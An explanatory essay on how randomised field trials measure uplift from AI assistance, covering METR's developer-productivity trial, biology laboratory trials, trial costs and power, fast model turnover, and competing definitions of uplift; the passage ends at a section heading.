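# Keeping field trials of AI assistance up to date as the tools change

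## What a field trial of AI assistance measures, and why benchmarks need one

A field trial of AI assistance is an experiment in which people do real or realistic work and researchers randomly choose who may use an AI tool, or on which tasks. It measures uplift, which is the effect of access to AI on what a person achieves, compared with a stated alternative such as working without AI. Uplift can be negative. Much of the evidence so far comes from software development. A trial takes months, and AI companies replace their leading models faster than that, so even a careful trial may produce results about tools that people have already stopped using. Anyone who relies on field trials therefore needs a way to keep the results current.

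Most published figures on what AI can do come from benchmarks rather than field trials. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with automatic marking, and the score is usually the percentage a model gets right. SWE-bench Verified, a much-cited programming benchmark, has 500 tasks from 12 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer changes to. Each task starts from an issue, a written report of a bug or missing feature that a human developer has since dealt with. As Epoch AI describes the procedure, the model receives the issue and the code as it stood before the human fix, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The patched code should then pass the tests that failed before the human fix, as well as those that passed both before and after it.

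Scoring a model's patches with tests is quick and takes little effort, because nobody has to read the patches and the same tests can be run on next month's model. But a score of 60% doesn't mean that the model can take over 60% of a developer's issues.

### What a score leaves out

This kind of benchmark can include an issue only if somebody wrote tests for its solution, and such issues may be more clearly defined than ordinary work. This caveat comes from *Research Update* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that studies the capabilities and possible dangers of AI systems.

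New code must also pass review. It enters a project only when a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, agrees to merge it. In a study from March 2026, METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a human or an AI had written each patch. Since reviewers are inconsistent, METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, scores based on the maintainers' decisions were about 24 percentage points below the automatic ones, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches were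 badly written, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the problem.

METR does not take this as the limit of what the models can do, because they had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas a human contributor gets comments and tries again. If the gap were constant, one could subtract it and keep using the benchmark. In METR's data, the maintainer-based scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic ones, but that difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and it shrinks to about 4 points when METR keeps only the models that led the field at their release. The evidence for the gap is solid, but its trend is unknown.

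A third omission is the work a project expects but doesn't describe in the issue. For the *Research Update*, METR took 18 issues from two mature projects and gave them to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, running as an agent (an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human input). It passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR staff then read 15 of the submissions and judged none of them ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed every human-written test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had inadequate documentation. METR estimated that a human would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of these four. The issues in the set had taken the original developers 1.3 hours on average. Four patches is a tiny sample, and the repair times are rough guesses by people who didn't maintain the projects, but the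 results suggest that a model could do well on the tests and still leave a good part of the job undone.

Finally, a benchmark tests a model without a user. In practice, someone has to write the prompt, wait, read the output, and fix or discard it, which takes time. But a user can also help a stuck model, so a model that fails a task on its own may still save its user time. No standard formula converts a benchmark score into hours saved, so measuring the savings requires timing people at work.

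### Random assignment, the control condition and the confidence interval

If a company compares developers who use AI with those who don't, the AI users may be more able or work on easier projects. Comparing each developer's AI-assisted tasks with their other tasks doesn't help much, because people use AI where they expect it to work. Both comparisons suffer from selection effects, which are distortions that arise because the people or tasks in one group differ from those in the other, or from those left out.

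Random assignment removes this problem. If a coin toss decides whether AI is available for a task, the decision doesn't depend on how hard the task is or how the developer feels about AI. Over many tasks, the two groups will differ only in access to AI, apart from differences due to chance.

The control condition is the set of tools the comparison group may use, and a result can't be interpreted without knowing it. The same tool could show a large effect compared with no AI and almost none compared with last year's model.

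Chance can still affect the result, because one group may happen to draw a few unusually hard tasks. Researchers express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. The procedure that produces a 95% interval would capture the true effect in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the experiment. If the whole interval lies on one side of zero, chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the result. The interval accounts only for chance, not for errors that come from studying unusual people or the wrong tasks.

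### METR's trial of early 2025

A randomised experiment can still be unrealistic. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) ran a controlled trial of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the programmer types. All participants had to build the same basic web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR described a trial they ran to find out what would happen on real work. They cite the Copilot result as a 56% speed-up, but object that few developers spend their days on such tasks and that the models had probably seen many similar servers in training. Other experiments did use real work but counted output, such as lines of code or the number of changes submitted. AI can raise these counts by making code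 wordier or by leading people to split one change into several.

Becker and colleagues had developers define their tasks before each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. They recruited 16 experienced contributors to large open-source projects, including scikit-learn (a machine-learning library) and the main Haskell compiler. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards for accepting new code.

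Each developer listed real issues they wanted to work on anyway, ideally ones that would take two hours or less. They forecast how long each issue would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether AI was allowed for that issue. The researchers randomised 25 early issues by a different scheme, but leaving those out changes little. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with AI disallowed.

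When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid for the subscriptions and gave a short training session. When AI was disallowed, developers could use search engines but no generative AI, including AI autocomplete. Becker told Patrick McKenzie in *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR* that this control condition was like software development in 2019.

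The developers reported how long they actively worked on each task, before and after another contributor reviewed the code, and usually recorded their screens. METR paid them $150 an hour.

The quantity of interest is the change in completion time,

$$S = \frac{\text{expected time with AI allowed}}{\text{expected time with AI disallowed}} - 1,$$

so that +19% means tasks took longer with AI and −18% would mean they took less time. A plain comparison of average times gives +34%. But by bad luck the AI-allowed tasks were a little harder: the developers had forecast 116 minutes for them without AI, on average, against 106 minutes for the others. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression,

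$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta\,\mathrm{AI}_i + \delta \log F_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $T_i$ is the time that task $i$ took, $\mathrm{AI}_i$ is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, $F_i$ is the developer's forecast without AI, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the forecast and the condition leave unexplained. Because the model works with logarithms, the effect is proportional, and $e^{\beta} - 1$ gives $S$. The forecasts can't bias the estimate, since the developers made them before the coin toss.

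The estimate was +19%. A February 2026 update (METR, 2026) gave the 95% interval as +2% to +39%. Those figures imply that $\beta$ is about 0.174, with a standard error of about 0.079. The interval is not symmetric around 19% because its ends are calculated by adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from $\beta$ and then converting the results to percentages.

Almost nobody expected this result. METR had also asked outside experts to predict it, and after the trial it asked the developers how much they thought AI had changed their speed.

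| Source of the estimate | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| The developers, before starting each task | −24% |
| The developers, after the trial | −20% |
| Measured | +19% (interval +2% to +39%) |

Benchmark scores did not predict this result either. METR notes that the best models at the time could solve 40–52% of the SWE-bench Verified issues on their own.

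The developers' estimate of AI's effect afterwards differed from the measured effect by about 40 percentage points, even though they had years of experience with their own code and had been recording their hours task by task. Their forecasts correlated fairly well with how long tasks really took (0.64 with AI, 0.59 without), so they could tell long tasks from short ones, but they misjudged how AI changed the time they took. Becker told McKenzie that, based on one small experiment, he would call self-reports unreliable but not systematically too optimistic. That seems right, and unreliability alone is a serious problem for anyone hoping to replace trials with a questionnaire.

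### How well the result holds up

The estimate depends on working times that the developers reported themselves, so Becker and colleagues checked these against the screen recordings. On the tasks where they could compare the two, the slowdown was 24% by self-reported time and 25% by recorded time. Developers also mostly complied with the ban on AI in the tasks that disallowed it. In 54 recordings of those tasks, Becker and colleagues found three uses of AI, at least one of them apparently accidental. In about 16% of the recordings where AI was allowed, the developer never prompted a model, so the trial measured the effect of having access to AI, which differs somewhat from the effect of using it.

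The estimated 19% slowdown is uncertain. The lower end of its interval is only just above zero, and the interval was somewhat wider when the researchers used a method that also allows for chance in which developers took part. It is fair to conclude that AI probably slowed these developers down and very likely didn't save them 20% of their time, but the precise figure of 19% deserves much less confidence.

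Some readers have objected that hourly pay rewards slowness. Becker and colleagues considered paying a bonus per completed task but decided against it, because developers might then have split their issues into smaller pieces or lowered their standards to finish sooner. They expected hourly pay to have little effect beyond encouraging people to take part. The rate was also the same in both conditions, so any general tendency to work slowly would largely cancel out. Pay could explain the result only if it slowed people down more when AI was available. This is possible, since waiting for a model gives people an excuse to idle, and the recordings do show a somewhat larger share of idle time with AI. But developers spent only about 4% of their time on those tasks waiting for output, so this is unlikely to account for the whole effect.

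Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five: the developers expected too much of AI and so may have overused it, they already knew their code very well, the projects were large and complex, the tools were unreliable, and the models lacked the unwritten knowledge that maintainers have. On tasks where AI was allowed, the developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. The researchers warn against relying on any one of these findings, because the trial was too small to test them separately.

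Most of the five causes are specific to the trial's setting, which limits how far the result generalizes. Becker and colleagues do not claim that AI slows down most developers, or that it would slow anyone down on a small new project or in unfamiliar code. A quarter of the developers in the trial did not slow down. Practice with the tools may also matter, but we can't tell from the data. The only developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer wrote to say that he had misreported his experience and also had more than 50 hours. Including him brought the estimated speedup for the group to about zero.

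The researchers also expected that more reliable or faster AI systems could reverse the result in the same setting, and such systems soon appeared. The developers had finished most of their tasks by the end of March 2025, before the release of Claude Opus 4, and the paper appeared in July. During that year, according to METR, a growing number of open-source developers began using agentic tools such as Claude Code and Codex, which can be given a whole task. By February 2026, METR thought it likely that AI was speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but its attempt to repeat the trial had produced only very weak evidence of how much. The +19% is still a measurement of 16 people using early-2025 tools, most of which had successors within months.

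## What a trial costs and how long it takes, against the pace of model releases

A field trial has six stages: design, ethics review, recruitment, the experiment itself, analysis and publication. Researchers seldom publish a budget or a full calendar for this work, so *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with people who have done it. RAND, a policy research institute, led the project. The team approached 53 experts in July and August 2025 and interviewed 16, for 30 to 70 minutes each. Two people independently searched every transcript for recurring themes. The interviews covered 16 studies, 15 of them randomised, with a median of 110 participants. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the findings reflect the problems of outside researchers better than they reflect how AI companies run their own trials.

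### The stages and their costs

Designing a trial means choosing the tasks, the outcome and the control condition, which can easily take longer than running a short experiment. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) describe a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a particular protein. The task took about three days, but they write that studies of this kind can take months to plan and run. Four of the five participants who could use ChatGPT o1 as well as the internet succeeded within two attempts, compared with three of the five who had the internet alone. With only ten people, this difference is not statistically significant.

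The task was also too easy. AI has little room to help if most of the control group can finish, although in this trial staff had helped anyone who got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues expect that finding a realistic task that is hard enough would require an immense investment in testing candidate tasks on volunteers. METR avoided most of that work because the developers in its trials supplied their own tasks.

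A review board must usually approve research on human participants before it starts, and changes need approval too, so a team that wants to change its tools or tasks halfway through should expect to go back to its board. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week laboratory trial of large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). On the second day, the researchers added an easier pass mark to the opening exercise because so few participants were passing it. Their board approved this and every other amendment.

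Recruitment costs depend on who the trial is about. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed had studied legal work with law students because practising lawyers' time was too expensive. Research on misuse is concerned with criminals or hostile states, who won't sign up at any price, so students or professionals stand in for them. Both substitutions save money or make a study possible, but the results are weaker evidence about the people the study is meant to describe.

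While the experiment runs, the main expense is usually participants' time. The 246 tasks in METR's early trial took 2.0 hours on average, according to Becker and colleagues. At $150 an hour, that comes to about $74,000. Analysis also takes staff time. METR hand-labelled 143 hours of screen recordings, noting what the developer was doing at a resolution of about ten seconds. Salaries probably exceed participant pay in a trial of this size. Four researchers at an assumed $150,000 a year each would cost $300,000 for half a year.

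Publication can require separate approval. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts had to authorise the release of the biology trial. Of the 16 studies that interviewees discussed with Paskov and colleagues, nine had been published, four were under review, and three were unlikely ever to be published because of security or commercial secrecy.

### How many tasks a trial needs

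The number of tasks largely determines the pay and the months. It depends on how much completion times vary for reasons other than AI, which can be worked out from the early trial's standard error of about 0.079 on the log scale. For $n_1$ tasks with AI allowed and $n_0$ without,

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sigma \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_0}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread (standard deviation) of log times that the developer's forecast and the AI condition leave unexplained. With 136 and 110 tasks the square root is 0.128, so $\sigma$ is about 0.62. This is a large spread. A task one standard deviation slower than predicted takes about 1.9 times as long as predicted.

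Power is the probability that a trial will find a statistically significant effect if there is a real effect of a given size. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. If half of the tasks allow AI, the total number needed is

$$N = \frac{4\sigma^2 (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{(\ln R)^2},$$

where $R$ is the completion time with AI divided by the time without it. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a 10% cut in time, $R$ is 0.9 and $N$ is about 1,090. If AI makes people 1.8 times as fast, $R$ is 1/1.8 and $N$ is only about 35. The table adds participant pay, at two hours per task.

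| True effect of AI | Tasks needed | Pay at $50 an hour | Pay at $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% less time | 4,590 | $459,000 | $1,377,000 |
| 10% less time | 1,090 | $109,000 | $327,000 |
| 20% less time | 240 | $24,000 | $72,000 |
| 1.8 times as fast (44% less time) | 35 | $3,500 | $10,500 |

METR's early trial was about the size listed in the third row, so it had a good chance of detecting a 20% cut but would probably have missed a 10% one. At the pace of its 16 developers, it would have needed about 70 developers to complete 1,090 tasks in the same period.

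Thirty-five tasks are enough to show that AI helps, but the 95% interval around an estimate of 1.8 would run from about 1.2 to 2.7. That range is too wide to help much in deciding how many people to hire or predicting how fast AI research is likely to speed up.

The formula also treats tasks as independent, but they come in clusters from the same developers. Because METR randomised tasks within each developer, this clustering matters mainly if AI helps some developers more than others, rather than if some are just faster. If we assume that AI's effect varies between developers with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the log scale, a trial would need at least 29 developers to detect a 10% cut, however many tasks each completed, and the numbers in the table would be too low.

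Collecting forecasts reduces the number of tasks a trial needs. The 0.62 would have been larger without the developers' forecasts, which had a correlation of about 0.6 with actual times. If the correlation is similar for log times, a trial without forecasts would need about one and a half times as many tasks for the same power. Asking a developer for two estimates before each task costs far less than paying for hundreds of extra hours.

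### A biology trial that was large but underpowered

Some work doesn't divide naturally into tasks as short as two hours. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. After everyone had received four hours of training in using LLMs, the researchers randomly assigned 77 to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Participants could attend 39 four-hour laboratory sessions from 26 June to 22 August 2025 and attempt five tasks modelling the steps by which a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants were told the goal of each task but not how to reach it. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

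The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people in the LLM group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. The LLM group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with LLMs cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

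The trial was the largest of its kind but still too small, because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with LLMs and 18.8% without. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% power would require about 250 people in each group by the standard formula for comparing two proportions, even with the researchers' one-sided test.

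Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial attended 37 sessions on average, for a total of about 22,600 hours, roughly 46 times as many as in METR's early trial. Hong and colleagues paid them by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol. At an assumed $20 an hour, the wages would come to about $450,000, or nearly $1.5 million for 500 participants, before laboratory space and materials.

The trial gave more information about outcomes that people reached more often. In cell culture, 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, just short of statistical significance. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the LLM group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated about a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis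 after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison, and the interval still includes no effect. Recording intermediate steps is nonetheless a good way to get more information from each paid hour. Their other suggestions, larger pilots and longer trials, would delay the results further.

### Trials and model releases on one calendar

Epoch AI tracks which model has the highest score on its Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led the longest in that period, at 98 days. Some of these changes in leader came from tiny differences in score, and several leads would be moderately longer if only statistically significant differences counted. A model can also still be useful after it loses the lead.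 But the three trials below all took longer, from start to results, than any model has led since GPT-4.

| Trial | Experiment | Results | Start to results | Some new models in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | February to June 2025 | July 2025 | about 5 months | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, Claude Opus 4, o3-pro |
| Hong and colleagues | 26 June to 22 August 2025 | 18 February 2026 | about 8 months | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 |
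| METR, repeat | from August 2025 | 24 February 2026 | about 6 months | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro |

GPT-5 took the lead on Epoch AI's scores on 7 August 2025. By the time METR reported on its repeat, the lead had changed at least four more times, passing to GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex. The Los Alamos pilot was even more out of date when its results were written up. Its model, o1, led from December 2024 until late March 2025, but the paper is dated December 2025.

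Much of the delay can come after the experiment. The biology trial's laboratory work took eight weeks, but its results appeared about six months after that work ended. METR published its early results within weeks of the end of its data period. The two aren't strictly comparable, because the biology team had more to do, including a security review. Still, preparing the analysis code while the experiment is running can probably save more time than shortening the experiment by a week or two.

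These trials are quick by the standards of economics. *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026), a note from the Center for Global Development (CGD), a think tank, examined 741 AI-related trials in the American Economic Association's registry. They averaged 11.3 months from planned start to planned end, long enough for more than three generations of models by CGD's count. A trial can take two years or more from the first plans to the final measurements. Trials can be faster in some settings. CGD mentions a classroom trial of AI-guided mathematics lessons in Sierra Leone that tested more than 1,700 students in eight weeks. Schools already bring many participants together, whereas METR had to recruit its developers from many separate projects.

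In *AI is rapidly changing education and research needs to keep up*, Alicea and McCormick (2026) propose building evidence in stages, with quick tests of design choices first and large trials only once a tool is stable and early results look good. This would avoid spending a trial's budget on a tool that doesn't work. The plan's weakness is that it requires a stable tool. A school product may stop changing, but the model underneath it will probably continue to change, and a researcher who waits for the model to stabilize may never run the trial.

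New models also arrive during a trial. The biology participants in the LLM group received GPT-5 on 7 August, about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, in the final week. Paskov and colleagues distinguish changes that reach everyone in the AI group at once from changes that reach only some of them. If everyone gets the new model together, the comparison with the control group remains fair, but the result describes access to a changing set of models. The biology result is therefore about the leading models of summer 2025, mostly those available in June. If participants in the AI group get different versions, they no longer receive the same treatment, and it becomes hard to say what the trial has measured.

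Providers sometimes change a model without announcing it. One interviewee, planning a cybersecurity study, noticed that a model had begun refusing requests it had previously accepted, although its name was the same, and the team could no longer access the earlier version. A model snapshot, which the provider agrees not to alter, would solve this problem, but participants in a long trial would be using an old model by the end.

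### The price of measuring again

A finished trial can't simply be repeated with a new model, because its participants have already done the tasks. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues described reviewers asking why a study hadn't tried other models as well. "It's not a static benchmark that you can just re-run," the expert said, since each new model would require a new group of participants. Another interviewee said that returning to the same people six months later is also a problem, because they will have become more used to working with LLMs and a different result may have little to do with the model.

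CGD points out that AI makes digital services cheaper to develop. If evaluation doesn't become cheaper too, it takes up a larger share of each project's budget, and funders often cap that share.

Software trials may have to pay participants more as developers become harder to recruit. When METR repeated its early trial, it cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour and collected more than 800 tasks. If these averaged two hours each, as in the early trial, the developers' pay came to about $80,000, little more than before, for over three times as many tasks. At the old rate it would have been $240,000. But recruitment became harder, partly because of the lower pay and mainly, METR believes, because more developers were reluctant to give up AI for half of their work. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay.

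Pay may have to rise as the tools improve, because developers lose more time when they work without AI. If AI makes a developer 1.8 times as fast, a job that takes an hour with AI takes an hour and 48 minutes without it, so the developer loses 48 minutes whenever a job like that is randomly assigned to be done without AI. Larger effects take fewer tasks to detect, which offsets some of the added cost. Even at $450 an hour, 35 two-hour tasks would cost only $31,500.

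The saving disappears when testing whether AI's effect has changed since the last trial. Both estimates then contain error, so two new trials of equal size would each need twice as many tasks as a single trial looking for an effect of the same size. If the speed-up rose from 1.8-fold to 2-fold, completion times with AI would fall by 10%. Detecting that change would take about 2,180 tasks in each trial, or $654,000 in pay per trial at $150 an hour. METR's early estimate is too imprecise to detect a change this small. Even if a new trial measured the effect perfectly, comparing it with METR's would reliably detect only a fall of about 20% or more in relative completion time, such as from 19% slower with AI to 5% faster.

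## Choosing the quantity to keep up to date

Two trials can show that AI's effect has changed only if both measured the same quantity. "The effect of AI" could refer to one particular model or to whatever tools people happen to use. It could be measured against no AI or last year's AI, and on the work people did before they had AI or the work they do now. These quantities can differ several-fold, and they go out of date at different rates. Researchers need to choose between them before designing a trial, because the choice determines which tools participants get, what the control group may use and where the tasks come from.

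### One model, or whatever people are using

A trial can give everyone in the AI group the same model snapshot, or it can let them use any tool they like, as METR did. A snapshot result never becomes false. If Claude Opus 4.6 saved a group of developers 20% of their time in spring 2026, that will still be true in 2028, although few people may care by then. A result about whatever tools people have describes a particular period, like an unemployment figure, so researchers have to measure it again to keep it current. A series of such results follows real practice, but the results can't show on their own whether a rise came from better models, better software around them or more skilful users.

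Providers now offer some ways to hold a model fixed. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each model ID (the name that software uses to request a model) refers to one snapshot, whose weights and configuration the company does not update. For models older than the 4.6 generation, Anthropic also accepts shorter names that point to the most recent snapshot, but it does not promise that these stay fixed. OpenAI's `chat-latest` similarly points to the Instant model currently used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* records an update to `chat-latest` on 24 June 2026, so a trial using that name would have switched models that day.

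Snapshots also become unavailable over time. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, but it can give as little as two weeks for a preview model. The GPT-5 snapshot of 7 August 2025 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, after sixteen months. That is long enough for a trial like METR's, but researchers probably won't be able to test the same snapshot again two years later.

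Keeping the same model doesn't keep the whole tool the same. Anthropic warns that the software that routes requests, screens them for safety and selects the model's words can change, occasionally altering behaviour slightly. Changes to the program people work in can matter more. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium on 4 March 2026 to reduce delays, and users soon complained that it seemed less intelligent. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. Software that called the models directly was unaffected. A trial of Claude Code in March could therefore have recorded a weaker effect even though the model hadn't changed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends pinning the model version, and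 it makes sense to pin the program's version and settings as well.

### When a tool changes during the trial

Suppose AI cuts completion times by 10% until the provider releases an update, and by 40% afterwards. If everyone gets the update on the same day, halfway through the tasks, the researchers will estimate a cut of about 27%, the average of the two effects on the log scale. If tasks were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI throughout the trial, the researchers can also estimate the effect separately before and after the update. Both comparisons are fair, although each estimate is less precise than the one for the whole trial, and some of the difference between them may come from participants' growing skill.

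An update that reaches only some participants is harder to deal with. If the researchers don't know who had which version, they can't separate the effects of the two versions. Even if they do know, a comparison between people with the old and new versions would suffer from selection effects, because the provider didn't assign versions at random. It may have started with certain customers or platforms.

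A tool can change for some requests and not others. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a fault that began on 5 August 2025 and at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%, according to InfoQ (2025), while other users saw normal performance. In spring 2026, three changes to Claude Code, including the lower reasoning effort, each affected a different share of use on a different schedule. Anthropic had trouble distinguishing complaints about these changes from ordinary variation in feedback, and its internal tests did not initially reproduce the problems. A research team with 16 developers would have had little chance of noticing them.

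### What the comparison group uses

The control condition needs as much thought as the tool. In the studies discussed in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues, some control groups had only basic internet search or other non-AI tools, while others had human experts or alternative software. Even "no AI" can be ambiguous. One expert pointed out that programmers already had autocomplete before Copilot, and that people stop calling some tools AI once they are used to them. Search engines that put an AI-written answer above their links now raise the same problem.

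A task might take 100 minutes with ordinary search, 80 minutes with the first year's AI, 60 with the second year's and 45 with the third year's. Compared with search, AI cuts the time by 20%, then 40%, then 55%. Compared with the previous year's AI, it cuts the time by 25% in both the second and third years. Anyone who reads only the year-on-year results sees a steady, moderate effect, although the task now takes less than half as long as it did with search. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem, in which the reference point moves gradually with common practice and a large absolute change goes unnoticed.

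Multiplying the year-on-year results gives the total (0.80 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.45), but only if the tasks stay the same, and each new result adds its own error. The alternative is to compare against a fixed date. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, proposes measuring in "2022-unassisted-engineer hours", the time a task would have taken an engineer in 2022 without AI. Since people are increasingly reluctant to work without AI, the essay suggests looking for old records of how long people took on tasks that are not in the models' training data.

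A fixed date isn't always the right choice. A company deciding whether to pay for an upgrade needs a comparison with the tool it already has. A developer worried that a new model could help someone make a weapon needs to know what the model adds beyond search and the models anyone can already download. The developer should update that comparison as those alternatives improve, but should also track the absolute level of capability, because a series of small additions could produce a dangerous capability without any single release looking important.

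### Old tasks, new tasks and value

AI also changes which tasks people do, because they shift their time towards tasks that it has made cheap. This is task substitution, and because of it, two teams could study the same people and tools and report very different effects. In May 2026, METR separated three measures:

- **Uplift on old tasks** is the time a typical day's work from before AI takes without AI, divided by the time it takes with AI.
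- **Uplift on new tasks** is the same ratio for the work people choose to do once they have AI, including any tasks for which they don't use it.
- **Uplift in value** is the value of what people produce with AI, divided by the value of what they produced before, when they are free to choose their tasks in both cases.

METR writes these ratios as percentage gains. An uplift of +33% means 8 hours of work takes 6 hours, a 25% cut in completion time.

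Suppose a software engineer works 8 hours a day. Without AI, each document and each pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) takes her an hour, and she produces four of each a day. AI halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't change the time a document takes. She still spends half her day on each kind of work, so she now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

$$\text{Uplift on old tasks} = \frac{4 \times 1 + 4 \times 1}{4 \times 1 + 4 \times 0.5} = \frac{8}{6}, \text{ or } +33\%$$

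$$\text{Uplift on new tasks} = \frac{4 \times 1 + 8 \times 1}{4 \times 1 + 8 \times 0.5} = \frac{12}{8}, \text{ or } +50\%$$

Uplift in value lies between the two. With AI, the engineer could finish her old day's work in 6 hours and spend the other 2 on more of the same, producing a third more of everything. If she chooses a different mix, it should be worth at least as much to her, so value has risen by at least 33%. The upper limit comes from what she could have done before AI. The new day's work would have taken her 12 hours, so she could have done two-thirds of it in 8. She chose the old mix instead, so that mix was worth at least two-thirds of the new one, and value has risen by at most 50%. In general,

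$$\text{uplift on old tasks} \le \text{uplift in value} \le \text{uplift on new tasks}.$$

Economists have long used the same reasoning to bound changes in the cost of living, where shoppers buy more of whatever has become cheaper. The proof in *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) assumes that people divide their time in the best possible way, which requires them to know how much AI helps with each task. It also assumes that AI never makes a task slower and that value is proportional to scale, so producing a third more of everything is worth exactly a third more. That last assumption could fail for a team that is running out of useful things to do.

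### Why the gap widens

In METR's more extreme example, a pull request takes 5 hours before AI and 1 hour after, while a document takes 1 hour throughout. METR assumes that the value of the engineer's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, so she does best by splitting her time equally between the two. In an 8-hour day, she completes four documents and an average of 0.8 pull requests before AI, and four of each after. With AI, her old day's work would take 4.8 hours instead of 8. Her new day's work takes 8 hours and would have taken 24 without AI. The table gives both examples and extends the calculation to a 20-fold speedup on pull requests.

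| Speed-up on pull requests | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | +33% | +41% | +50% |
| 5 times | +67% | +124% | +200% |
| 20 times | +90% | +347% | +950% |

Uplift on old tasks can never exceed +100% here, because the documents still take 4 hours however fast the pull requests become. Uplift on new tasks has no such limit, because the engineer does more and more pull requests and each one counts at the full time it would have taken without AI. As the speed-up on pull requests grows from 5 times to 20 times, someone tracking old tasks would report a modest improvement, while someone tracking new tasks would report a very large one.

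The largest overestimates come from what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. Cunningham and Whitfill report that one of them began building personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. An app that would have taken him months now took minutes, but he had built almost none before, which suggests they weren't worth much to him. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, gives examples from work, such as building a tool to display the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check.

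If someone spends an hour with AI on a task that would have taken 25 hours by hand, the result should be worth at least an hour of their ordinary work, or they would have done the ordinary work instead. The result is probably worth less than 25 hours of ordinary work, or they would have done the task before they had AI. Uplift on new tasks counts it as 25 hours. With large enough speed-ups, this measure can overstate the gain in value by any factor.

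Self-reports fit this pattern. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent claimed to work 3 times as fast with AI, but the medians on three questions about value were between 1.4 and 2 times. Because these are opinions, they are much better evidence that the gain in speed exceeds the gain in value than they are of the size of either gain.

### When the ordering fails

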